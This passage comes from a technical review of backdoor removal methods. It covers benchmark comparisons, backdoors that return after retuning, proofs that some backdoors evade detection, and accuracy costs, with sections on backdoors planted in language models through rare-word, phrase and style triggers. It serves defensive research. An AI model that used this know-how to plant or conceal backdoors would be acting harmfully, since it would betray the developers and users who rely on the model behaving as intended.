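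*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) measured backdoor recovery directly with the retuning test that the BI-BAU study later used. It compared five repair methods on four attacks and several architectures and datasets. All five left low attack success rates at first, but the backdoors came back quickly. The average recovery was about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST, a method from the same research group.

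Two controls strengthen this result. Clean networks did not acquire the backdoor from the same brief retuning, so the repaired networks must have kept something that clean ones lack. The backdoor also did not return in networks that Min and colleagues had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, which shows that a thorough repair is possible.

The ANP result seems to contradict most directly the idea that a backdoor sits in a separate part of the network. If the whole backdoor had been in the pruned channels, the network should have had to learn it from scratch, as a clean one would. But this reasoning holds only if those channels stayed off during further training. In networks with batch normalisation, ANP prunes a channel by setting its scale and shift values to zero, and further training can raise them again unless they are frozen.

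Min and colleagues also tested whether changes to the input alone could revive the backdoor. The changes they first found also fooled clean networks, probably because they were ordinary adversarial examples. The researchers had to add a term that penalised fooling clean networks. Any claim that input changes revive a backdoor needs the same check against clean networks.

To explain the difference between repairs, they looked at the straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones:

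weights on the line = (1 − t) · repaired weights + t · backdoored weights, with t from 0 to 1

Ordinary repairs had not moved the network far enough along this line, so a little training could return it to the region where the backdoor works. Repair with the real trigger had moved it further away. The paper's method, Path-Aware Minimization, computes each update at a point on the line and applies it to the repaired network, which pushes the network further from its backdoored state. The paper reports that attack success then stayed low after retuning. But the method uses reconstructed triggered images to measure the line, so it probably works only as well as the reconstruction.

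A dormant backdoor poses a greater risk if others will download the model and fine-tune it on data they haven't checked. Retuning requires someone to train the repaired model on triggered examples, which is unlikely if its owner never trains it again.

### Limits from theory

Experiments can only show that particular methods fail on particular backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under common cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient detector.

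One of their results applies to any classifier but assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor the classifier so that no efficient procedure will find even one input where the original and backdoored versions differ. A defender who can inspect the weights may still find signs of the backdoor, so this result doesn't rule out pruning.

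Another result covers a defender who sees all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models, which compute many random features and train only the final weights. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve "continuous learning with errors", a problem that involves finding a hidden periodic pattern in noisy data. Under that assumption, no efficient detector can reliably tell backdoored models of this kind from clean ones, which rules out any score that could do so and be computed in reasonable time. The theorem doesn't cover the deep networks in the experiments above, where scores often find something.

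A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable, because a defender can apply a repair without knowing whether the model needs it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops methods that only query the model and assume nothing about its weights or the trigger. They do assume that the model is right on most inputs and that the correct labels follow a known kind of mathematical rule.

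A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label says whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The defender doesn't know which positions count. Write 0 for even and 1 for odd, and add bits so that 1 + 1 = 0. Then, for any input x and any random string r,

label(x) = label(x + r) + label(r).

The defender wants the label of an input x that contains a trigger. They choose a random string r, query the model on x + r and r instead of x, and add the two answers. Each string on its own is completely random, so if the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, including every input with the trigger, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

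The paper proves results of this kind for richer rules. One method removes every backdoor at once if the correct labels are close to a function with a few dominant frequencies. More efficient methods correct the answer for one input at a time if the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. Photographs and text have no obvious rule of this sort. For example, adding random pixels to a picture of a stop sign gives an image whose correct label can't be used to infer the original's label.

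## Which families remove backdoors best under the same tests?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce the method they test. The attacks, networks and amount of clean data differ from paper to paper, so an attack success rate of 2% in one paper and 5% in another is weak evidence that the first method is better. Dunnett and colleagues ran the largest comparison under common conditions, testing 16 removal methods on image classifiers in 122,236 runs. They used BackdoorBench, whose creators, Wu and colleagues, had published 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences.

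### The set-up

Dunnett and colleagues trained backdoored networks with eight attacks: BadNets, Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA, BPP, WaNet and the input-aware attack. They used three datasets (CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet), four architectures (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large) and poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 288 settings. In each setting, they tested the repair methods with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class and repeated every repair ten times with different images.

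A complete grid would have taken 138,240 runs, but Neural Cleanse ran only on CIFAR-10, and the code for i-BAU did not work with MobileNet. CLP uses no images, so nothing varies between repeats. If CLP ran once per setting, these exceptions would bring the total to about 122,000, close to the published figure.

The 16 methods are 15 of the 18 in the survey, plus plain fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues left out MESA and BAERASER because both need advance knowledge of the trigger. They left out BCU because it assumes access to a second, different dataset, and a fair test would have meant repeating the runs with several such datasets. This reason is less convincing, because Pang and colleagues got their best BCU results with images of the same kind as the training data, so BCU could have used the same mitigation sets as the other methods.

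Dunnett and colleagues used the toolkit's default settings, or those from the original papers and code, instead of tuning the methods to each attack. This is realistic, because a defender can't see the attack success rate, but it penalises methods whose best settings change with the dataset. BNP and CLP, for example, ran with a threshold of three standard deviations on all three datasets, although Zheng and colleagues had used four and five on Tiny ImageNet.

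### Results by family

The benchmark's baselines, both from 2018, are Fine-Pruning for the pruning methods and plain fine-tuning for the rest. The table compares each method's typical results with its baseline's on attack success rate, recovery, and loss of clean accuracy.

| Family | Method | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: Fine-Pruning** | | |
| Score-based | BNP | About the same on all three measures |
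| Score-based | CLP | About the same, but accuracy loss varies much more |
| Masking | ANP | About the same, but attack success and recovery vary more |
| Masking | AWM, RNP | Little accuracy lost, but high attack success and poor recovery |
| Additive | NPD | About the same, and better on no measure |
| Additive | MM-BD | High attack success and poor recovery |
| Synthesis-unlearning | Neural Cleanse | Worse attack success and recovery (CIFAR-10 only) |
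| **Baseline: plain fine-tuning** | | |
| Traditional | FT-SAM | Better attack success and recovery, more accuracy lost |
| Traditional | FST | Slightly better attack success and accuracy, worse recovery |
| Distillation | NAD | About the same, but accuracy loss varies more |
| Adversarial training | SAU | Better attack success and recovery, more accuracy lost |
| Adversarial training | PBE | Similar attack success and recovery, more accuracy lost |
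| Adversarial training | i-BAU | Worse on all three measures |

No other pruning method had better medians than Fine-Pruning on all three measures. Fine-tuning may explain part of this result, because Fine-Pruning ends with a round of it, while methods such as BNP, CLP and ANP only remove channels.

AWM and RNP did worse than ANP, although both were designed to improve on it. The settings may partly explain RNP's result. Fine-Pruning and ANP had an accuracy tolerance of 0.1, so they could keep pruning until the network had lost about a tenth of its accuracy, while RNP's limit was 0.02. A method that stops earlier keeps more accuracy but is more likely to leave the backdoor in place.

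The medians also hide many failures. If seven out of ten repairs leave an attack success rate of 2% and the other three leave 95%, the median is 2%, but the average is about 30% and three of the ten models still have a working backdoor. Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP all had low medians with a long tail of failures like these. FT-SAM and SAU varied less, which matters as much as their lower medians because the defender can't tell which repairs have failed.

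Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim. They particularly criticize recovery, which remained poor and unpredictable even for the two best methods. Methods that model the trigger showed no substantial improvement in recovery, although modelling it should help them teach the network the right answer.

### With very few clean images

With two images per class (20 in total on CIFAR-10, 86 on the traffic signs and 400 on Tiny ImageNet), the fine-tuning methods lost much more clean accuracy than the pruning methods. Recovery also became clearly worse for FT-SAM, PBE and NAD, and somewhat worse for SAU. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since neither FT-SAM nor FST limits how much the whole network's weights can change to fit so few images.

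BNP and ANP kept about the same accuracy and recovery however much data they had, though ANP left higher attack success rates with less data. NPD lost more accuracy. It belongs to the pruning group but trains a new layer, so it can also overfit.

Pruning's steadiness mainly helps preserve accuracy. In the IMS comparison, with two images per class, Fine-Pruning lost much less accuracy than FT-SAM but left a much higher attack success rate. A defender with 20 images therefore has to choose between a less accurate network and one that may still have its backdoor.

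### Which backdoors are hardest to remove?

Blended and SSBA, which both change the whole image slightly, were the hardest attacks for most methods. BNP did well against BPP but did worst of the leading methods against Blended. FT-SAM was weakest against Blended and SSBA, and SAU was weakest against SSBA and WaNet. BadNets is the oldest attack and has the simplest trigger, yet results against it varied widely for every leading method except FT-SAM and SAU.

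More surprisingly, most methods did better against dynamic triggers, which change from image to image, than against static ones. The dynamic attacks were SSBA, the input-aware attack, BPP and WaNet. SSBA was one of the hardest attacks, so the good results must come mainly from the other three.

BackdoorBench trains networks differently for those three attacks, in which the attacker controls training. Xu and colleagues found that its default schedule for them never lowers the learning rate. This leaves the networks under-trained, so fine-tuning can improve the accuracy and recovery ratios whether or not the backdoor was easy to remove. The under-training doesn't explain the lower attack success rates, but it makes comparisons between static and dynamic triggers less reliable.

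The choice of network also affected the results. CLP reduced accuracy much more on EfficientNet, and ANP and NPD left higher attack success rates on MobileNet. SAU was the most consistent across the four architectures. FT-SAM's medians were fairly stable, but it tended to leave more working backdoors on architectures where it seldom seriously damaged accuracy, and fewer where it did so more often.

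Recovery was generally worse on harder datasets, except with CLP and SAU. Attack success rates after repair were also higher on harder tasks for ANP, NPD, FT-SAM and SAU. Contrary to an earlier BackdoorBench study, the poisoning ratio made little difference to most methods, although FT-SAM did worse at low ratios.

### Does it help to assume the right kind of trigger?

Dunnett and colleagues found no clear sign that methods that search for a surrogate trigger work better when the norm limiting its size suits the real trigger. Methods with an ℓ1 limit, which should suit small patches, were not much better against them, and methods with an ℓ2 limit, which should suit faint changes to the whole image, still had trouble with Blended and SSBA.

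There is little evidence about the ℓ1 norm. Of the three methods that Dunnett and colleagues place in this group, the comparison omits MESA and BAERASER and includes Neural Cleanse on only one dataset. They count AWM as an ℓ2 method, although the formula they print for it uses the ℓ1 norm, as does Chai and Chen's paper. Moving AWM to the ℓ1 group would add another method with poor results. But the methods also differ in how they search and how they repair the network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the norm. A cleaner test would change only the norm within one method.

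In the benchmark, NPD, PBE and SAU, which search for a separate change for each image, did better than AWM and i-BAU, which search for one change shared by all images. Dunnett and colleagues attribute SAU's lead over NPD and PBE to its favoring changes that fool the original and current models in the same way. They suggest that PBE, which doesn't favor such changes, is hurt by changes that lead to classes other than the attacker's target, especially when clean images are scarce.

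### A second comparison, on larger images

In a study published in November 2025, Abad and colleagues first reviewed 183 papers to see how researchers test their own defences. A typical evaluation used three datasets (usually including CIFAR-10 or MNIST), one to three types of network and at most five attacks. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, and only nine papers measured how well hidden their attacks were.

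Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to get around it. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. In the other papers, a low attack success rate shows only that the method works against attackers who did not expect it.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 of their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and two that the other benchmark did not include, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is an adversarial change that works on many images, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

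Most of the 16 defences screen the training data, change the training process or flag suspicious inputs. Only two methods from the seven families, NAD and i-BAU, were tested as repairs. Neural Cleanse was tested only as a detector. The table gives average results for NAD and i-BAU, with ranges over the four poisoning rates. The accuracy before repair is a simple average over attacks and architectures.

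| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | NAD | about 75% | 62–65% | 21–33% |
| CIFAR-100 | i-BAU | about 75% | 38–40% | 25–26% |
| ImageNet-1K | NAD | about 71% | 0.1% | 43–50% |
| ImageNet-1K | i-BAU | about 71% | 1–2% | 0.1–4% |

NAD was among the best defences on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, it kept accuracy above 90% and cut attack success to between 10% and 18%. On CIFAR-100, it cut attack success to 1% or less for local and additive triggers, so its higher averages in the table come from the other attacks. These averages are best compared with the undefended rates on CIFAR-100, where the five attacks succeeded only about 74% of the time, and WaNet less than half the time.

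On ImageNet-1K, both methods destroyed the network, leaving an accuracy of 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. NAD's attack success rate of about 50% is probably an average over ruined networks that each give the same answer to every image, not a sign that half of the triggered images still activated a backdoor. Such a network has an attack success rate of 100% if its answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. The published averages fit this explanation, since they are all either 50% or 42.9%, which is three-sevenths.

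i-BAU's low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K is equally misleading. Abad and colleagues also scored how much each defence's attack success rate changed from one dataset to another, by averaging its distance from its own mean. With rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, the mean is 30% and the score is (20 + 0 + 20)/3, or about 13. i-BAU had one of the lowest scores, which ought to be a sign of reliability, but on ImageNet-1K it kept attack success low by making the network useless.

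These failures show that a defender can't move distillation and adversarial training to a much larger task without adjusting them. The two methods might still work on large datasets with different settings. Abad and colleagues used the defaults from each method's official code, which its developers had mostly chosen for small images, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences.

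### Why the two studies can disagree

NAD looks ordinary in the first benchmark and strong in the second, partly because the benchmarks compare it with different methods. Dunnett and colleagues included plain fine-tuning and found that NAD performed about as well, while Abad and colleagues did not include it. NAD can therefore lead the second table without being better than plain fine-tuning, the simplest method in the first.

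The two studies also share no datasets and only three attacks. Dunnett and colleagues report medians and Abad and colleagues report averages, so a method that usually works but sometimes fails completely will look better in Dunnett's study. i-BAU did poorly in both, so its weakness under default settings is one of the better-supported findings.

Several families received little testing in either study. In the first, NAD is the only distillation method, and the synthesis-unlearning results come from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that repaired the networks by pruning. Other methods of this kind, such as MARTINI, came later. The second study tests no score-based, masking, additive, traditional or synthesis-unlearning methods, but it includes a vision transformer. All four architectures in the first study are convolutional.

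### When every method gets its best stopping point

Default settings can make a good method look bad, so it helps to compare methods without relying on them. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, and the BadNets, WaNet and input-aware attacks. Each method repaired the same backdoored network three times, with 5% of the training data. From several versions of each repair, they selected the most accurate one with an attack success rate of 10% or less. A real defender couldn't do this, so the results are close to a best case.

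Even then, plain fine-tuning and NAD never reached 10% against the input-aware attack on any of the three datasets. Fine-Pruning, ANP, i-BAU and D3 (a newer method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values) all did. The older methods worked well against BadNets. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, with the largest loss of accuracy in any one class in the last column.

| Method | Attack success rate after repair | Change in clean accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
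|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 points | 14 points |
| Fine-Pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 points | 16 points |
| NAD | 0.9% | −9.0 points | 30 points |
| ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 points | 52 points |
| i-BAU | 0.8% | −4.6 points | 29 points |
| D3 | 2.1% | −7.7 points | 30 points |

ANP's repair did well on the usual measures, with less than two points of accuracy lost, but the network lost more than half of its accuracy on one class, which was the attacker's target class in all three runs. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 52 points in one of them lowers the average by only about half a point. The loss on the target class fits the earlier evidence that some channels serve both the backdoor and the normal task, since switching them off could damage the network's ability to recognise that class. However, in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method that Song and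 colleagues report, the target was not the worst-affected class in any run.

### Language models

None of these three comparisons includes language models, which have their own removal methods. Zeng, Niu and colleagues tested four of these methods under the same conditions in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026). One was BEEAR, which searches for a shared shift in the model's internal signals. They used backdoors triggered by a rare word, a natural phrase or a style of sentence, and planted each both with wrong labels on the poisoned examples and with correct ones (clean-label). The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three triggers and three datasets.

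| Method | Wrong-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

No method worked well on both wrong-label and clean-label backdoors. BEEAR and CRoW removed most of the wrong-label backdoors but had little effect on the clean-label ones, while RepGuard did the opposite. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker planted the backdoor can't tell which method to choose.

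Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause. In Gemma-2-9B, they examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. For wrong-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of these features activated mainly when the poisoned model received a triggered input. For clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 also responded to ordinary text. The clean-label backdoors therefore overlapped more with the model's normal processing, which may be why methods that remove more separate backdoors fail on them.

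## What does removal cost?

Removing a backdoor takes clean data and computing time, usually lowers accuracy, and requires settings that the defender can't test against the attack. The table compares the seven families on these four measures. The accuracy column shows how many percentage points each method took off the accuracy of a network without a backdoor, so none of that loss comes from removing one. The last column counts the settings, as listed by Dunnett and colleagues, that balance the parts of each method's objective or determine its pruning threshold.

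| Family | Clean data and labels | Accuracy lost without a backdoor | Computing time | Weights to set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | None for CLP, unlabelled images for BNP, labelled for Fine-Pruning | 1.05 (Fine-Pruning) | Seconds for BNP and CLP | Fine-Pruning 0, BNP 1, CLP 1 |
| Masking | Labelled images | 2.49 or 6.44 (ANP) | About a minute for ANP | RNP 0, ANP 1, AWM 3 |
| Additive | Labelled images | No figure | About a minute for NPD, plus a little on every later input | MM-BD 1, NPD 3 |
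| Traditional | Labelled images | 0.13 (plain fine-tuning) | Seconds to minutes; FT-SAM computes two gradients per step | FT-SAM 0, FST 1 |
| Distillation | Labelled for NAD, unlabelled for BCU | 0.33 (NAD) | Two networks run at every step | BCU 0, NAD 1 |
| Synthesis-unlearning | Labelled images; MESA and BAERASER also need the target class | 1.31 (Neural Cleanse) | One search per class, so hours with over 1,000 classes | Neural Cleanse 1, MESA 1, BAERASER 2 |
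| Adversarial training | Labelled images | 2.70 (SAU), 5.70 (i-BAU) | A new search at every step; seconds for i-BAU on CIFAR-10 | PBE 0, i-BAU 0, SAU 3 |

The times come from papers that used different hardware and stopping points, so only large differences in time are meaningful. The accuracy figures are easier to compare because they all come from one experiment.

### Accuracy lost when there is nothing to remove

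Papers usually report only how much accuracy the poisoned network loses during repair. Xu and colleagues apply the same repair, with the same amount of clean data, to each poisoned network and to a never-poisoned twin that shares its random seed.

BackdoorBench trained eleven such pairs on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets attack and a PreAct-ResNet18, with 5% of the training data for the repair. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, with gains shown as negative losses.

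| Method | Loss on the twin | Loss on the poisoned network | Backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 | 1.01 | 11 of 11 |
| NAD | 0.33 | 2.10 | 11 of 11 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.05 | −0.22 | 11 of 11 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.31 | 1.53 | 8 of 11 |
| ANP | 2.49 | 6.50 | 11 of 11 |
| SAU | 2.70 | 1.39 | 11 of 11 |
| i-BAU | 5.70 | 3.85 | 11 of 11 |

All seven methods lowered the twin's accuracy, though fine-tuning barely did. On twins trained with no poisoned images instead of the usual ten, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

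SAU's two figures show why the usual column can mislead. On average, SAU lowered the twin's accuracy from 93.7% to 91.0% and the poisoned network's from 91.6% to about 90.3%. The poisoned network lost less mainly because it started about two points lower. The published loss of 1.39 points therefore understates SAU's effect on a healthy network by almost half.

ANP's figure of 2.49 is too favourable because BackdoorBench uses the attack success rate to set the pruning threshold. A twin has no working attack, so its threshold is set more or less by chance, and the loss ranged from 0 to 8.84 points. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't depend on the attack success rate, the average loss rose to 6.44 points. They explain that, under the original rule, ANP barely prunes a network without a backdoor. A real defender can't use the original rule, so the higher figure is more realistic.

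Neural Cleanse leaves a network unchanged if its detector finds no backdoor. But the detector raised a false alarm on five of the eleven twins, which lost an average of 2.71 points in the repair that followed. It also missed the backdoor in three of the poisoned networks.

Abad and colleagues also ran defences on clean models, using CIFAR-100. Average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after i-BAU. Their poisoned networks had about the same accuracy after i-BAU, so most of the damage it did on this dataset was unrelated to the backdoor. Most of the papers they surveyed don't discuss what a defence does to a clean model.

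### Why some repairs seemed to raise accuracy

Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which lets the network settle and improves its accuracy. BackdoorBench never lowers the rate for WaNet, BPP or the input-aware attack. Xu and colleagues traced this to the configuration files, which schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training ends. The attacks' original code used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

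One experiment tested whether the schedule mattered by swapping it between two attacks and changing nothing else. The table shows the loss for the matching models that were never poisoned, averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never lowered (default) | 91.5% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Lowered | 94.2% | 0.78 |
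| BadNets | Lowered (default) | 93.7% | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never lowered | 91.1% | −2.08 |

In 131 of 132 individual results, the direction of the accuracy change followed the training schedule, not the attack. The repairs raised accuracy because they completed the training. Before repair, the average accuracy of the default and fully trained twins differed by about three points across the four recipes, but after fine-tuning it differed by only 0.3 points. FT-SAM likewise raised accuracy by 2.14 points on the default WaNet twin and lowered it by 1.09 points on the fully trained one.

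Anyone who receives an under-trained model does gain accuracy, but not from removing the backdoor. For example, the paper that introduced the CGD method reports a 3.4% accuracy gain under WaNet. When Xu and colleagues reran CGD, the never-poisoned twin also gained 2.43 points. After they corrected the schedule, the twin lost 0.41 points. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full relied on such gains to claim that the defence doesn't reduce accuracy.

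The schedule has little effect on how methods rank under a single attack, because they all start from the same network. It does affect comparisons of accuracy losses between attacks, and averages across attacks. BackdoorBench's overall rating also hides the problem, because it counts any gain in accuracy as a loss of zero.

### What the twins cannot show

Averaged over the seven methods, repair lowers the accuracy of the poisoned networks by 2.34 points and that of their twins by 1.98. The difference, 0.36 points, is an unreliable measure of the accuracy lost to removing the backdoor, because the poisoned networks start 2.06 points below their twins and may have less accuracy to lose. After the repair, the poisoned networks are 2.42 points below their twins, but most of that gap was there before the repair began.

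Xu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of starting with a worse network. They trained clean networks that were slightly worse than the twins, either by mislabeling some training images or by using fewer images. The repairs fixed much of the damage from wrong labels but not the damage from missing data. Removal accounts for about 64% of the reported loss if poisoning behaves like wrong labels, but −3%, effectively zero, if it behaves like missing data. The uncorrected share is 15%. The paper therefore makes no correction and leaves undetermined how much of the loss comes from removal itself.

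The twin's loss doesn't depend on this question, since there is nothing to subtract, but it varies from one training run to the next. Replacing the twin with another clean network from the same recipe changed the result by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, but by more than 1.5 points for Neural Cleanse, ANP and i-BAU, so a single run is weak evidence of how much loss those three cause.

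### What to expect when a backdoor is unlikely

Someone who downloads a model seldom knows whether it has a backdoor. If the probability is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

expected loss = (1 − p) · loss on the twin + p · loss on the poisoned network.

If a model has a 10% chance of containing a BadNets backdoor, fine-tuning has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 1.01, or about 0.22 points. For SAU it is 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39, or about 2.57 points. SAU's expected loss is nearly twelve times as large, even though the published losses for backdoored models are similar, at 1.01 points for fine-tuning and 1.39 for SAU. The same calculation gives 0.51 for NAD, 0.92 for Fine-Pruning, 1.33 for Neural Cleanse, 2.89 for ANP and about 5.5 for i-BAU.

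The probability that a network has a backdoor can even change which of two methods is better. SAU has a lower loss than NAD on a poisoned network, but NAD has the lower expected loss unless the chance of a backdoor is above about 77%. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals on BadNets. They looked for them only after a preplanned test had failed, and none held up on WaNet or Blended, so the exact crossover points are not very reliable. The general conclusion that the probability matters is safer, because a defender who repairs every download will mostly be repairing clean models.

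This formula covers only lost accuracy. It puts no price on a backdoor that survives the repair.

### Cheap repairs that leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning, NAD and Fine-Pruning had the three lowest losses on the twins, and all three removed BadNets every time. Xu and colleagues then ran them on 23 networks with other backdoors: Blended, LF, Refool and FTrojanNN, which alters an image's frequency components. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less. The three methods removed the backdoor in one of 69 attempts.

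On the matching twins, losses were as low as before, at 0.1 to 0.2 points for fine-tuning and about one point for Fine-Pruning. On Blended, the attack still succeeded on average 88% of the time after fine-tuning, 68% after NAD and 13% after Fine-Pruning, which weakened the attack considerably but did not meet the standard. The methods with higher losses did better. Of the eight Blended networks, ANP removed the backdoor from six, i-BAU from five and SAU from four.

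### How more clean data lowers the price

The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues measured this on their own ResNet-18 networks, using a harsher version of Fine-Pruning that removes 30% of the channels in every larger layer, not just the last one. The table shows losses for networks without a backdoor and removal counts for their counterparts poisoned with BadNets.

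| Clean data, as a share of the training set | Fine-Pruning: loss | Fine-Pruning: removed | Fine-tuning: loss | Fine-tuning: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% (50,000 images) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-Pruning removed the backdoor almost every time, and the extra data mostly helped it regain accuracy lost in pruning. Its accuracy loss fell from 3.79 to 0.28 points. In five well-known defence papers, the main method's reported loss is between 0.2 and 3.6 points, leaving out one reported gain. Changing the number of clean images can shift a single method's loss across nearly that whole range, so a reported loss means little if the paper doesn't give the amount of data.

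Fine-tuning's loss, by contrast, first rose with more data, because the number of passes was fixed and each pass over a larger set updates the weights more times. With 500 images the loss was very small, but fine-tuning removed no backdoors.

### Running time

Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the 183 papers they surveyed report how long the defence takes. In their own study, 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half per run. That average includes defences that train a network from scratch, so the average for repairing an already trained model is probably lower.

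Three defences that are not among the removal methods compared here (Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB) failed to finish within ten hours in some settings. According to the study, the delays came from clustering the network's internal features and from repeated gradient-based searches, both of which become much slower as datasets grow. Adversarial training also relies on repeated searches, so its short running times on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger datasets. On ImageNet-1K, several runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

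A defence's running time can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor. Some defences ran faster on clean models and others ran slower, possibly because they kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there. Abad and colleagues recommend that papers report running times with and without the defence on the same hardware.

### Settings that nobody can check

The defender has to make more choices than the weight counts in the first table show. Fine-Pruning has none of these weights, but the defender must still decide how much accuracy to give up before pruning stops. RNP needs one threshold for unlearning and another for recovery. PBE and i-BAU need a limit on the size of the input change, and every method that trains network weights needs a learning rate and a stopping point.

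In ordinary machine learning, developers try several hyperparameter values on validation data and keep the best. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender could use this method only to limit the loss of clean accuracy, and would have to take the validation images from a mitigation set that may already be very small.

A defender who tunes for accuracy alone tends to choose a repair too weak to remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 of their own BadNets networks at several learning rates, using 5% of the training data. At a rate of 0.02, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one network and lowered the accuracy of clean networks by about one point. At 0.05, it removed the backdoor from all 14, but clean networks lost about 4.4 points.

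The same thing happened in a language model. In an exploratory test, Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B that made it produce a fixed text after a rare string of characters. They then tried 17 fine-tuning settings and measured how much each lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The six settings with the smallest drops lowered the score by 2.9 to 4.4 points and left attack success rates of 44% to 96%. Among the settings that removed the backdoor, the smallest drop was 5.4 points, and the same setting lowered the never-poisoned version's score by 5.7 points.

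Even with fixed settings, the choice of clean examples can change the result. The researchers also tested Fine-mixing, which averages the backdoored weights with those of the original pretrained model and then fine-tunes the mixture. They repeated one setting with three random draws of 2,000 clean examples. Fine-mixing removed the backdoor each time, but the poisoned model gained about half a point with one draw, gained 0.7 points with another and lost 8.6 with the third. The never-poisoned version lost between 0.6 and 4.5 points with the same draws.
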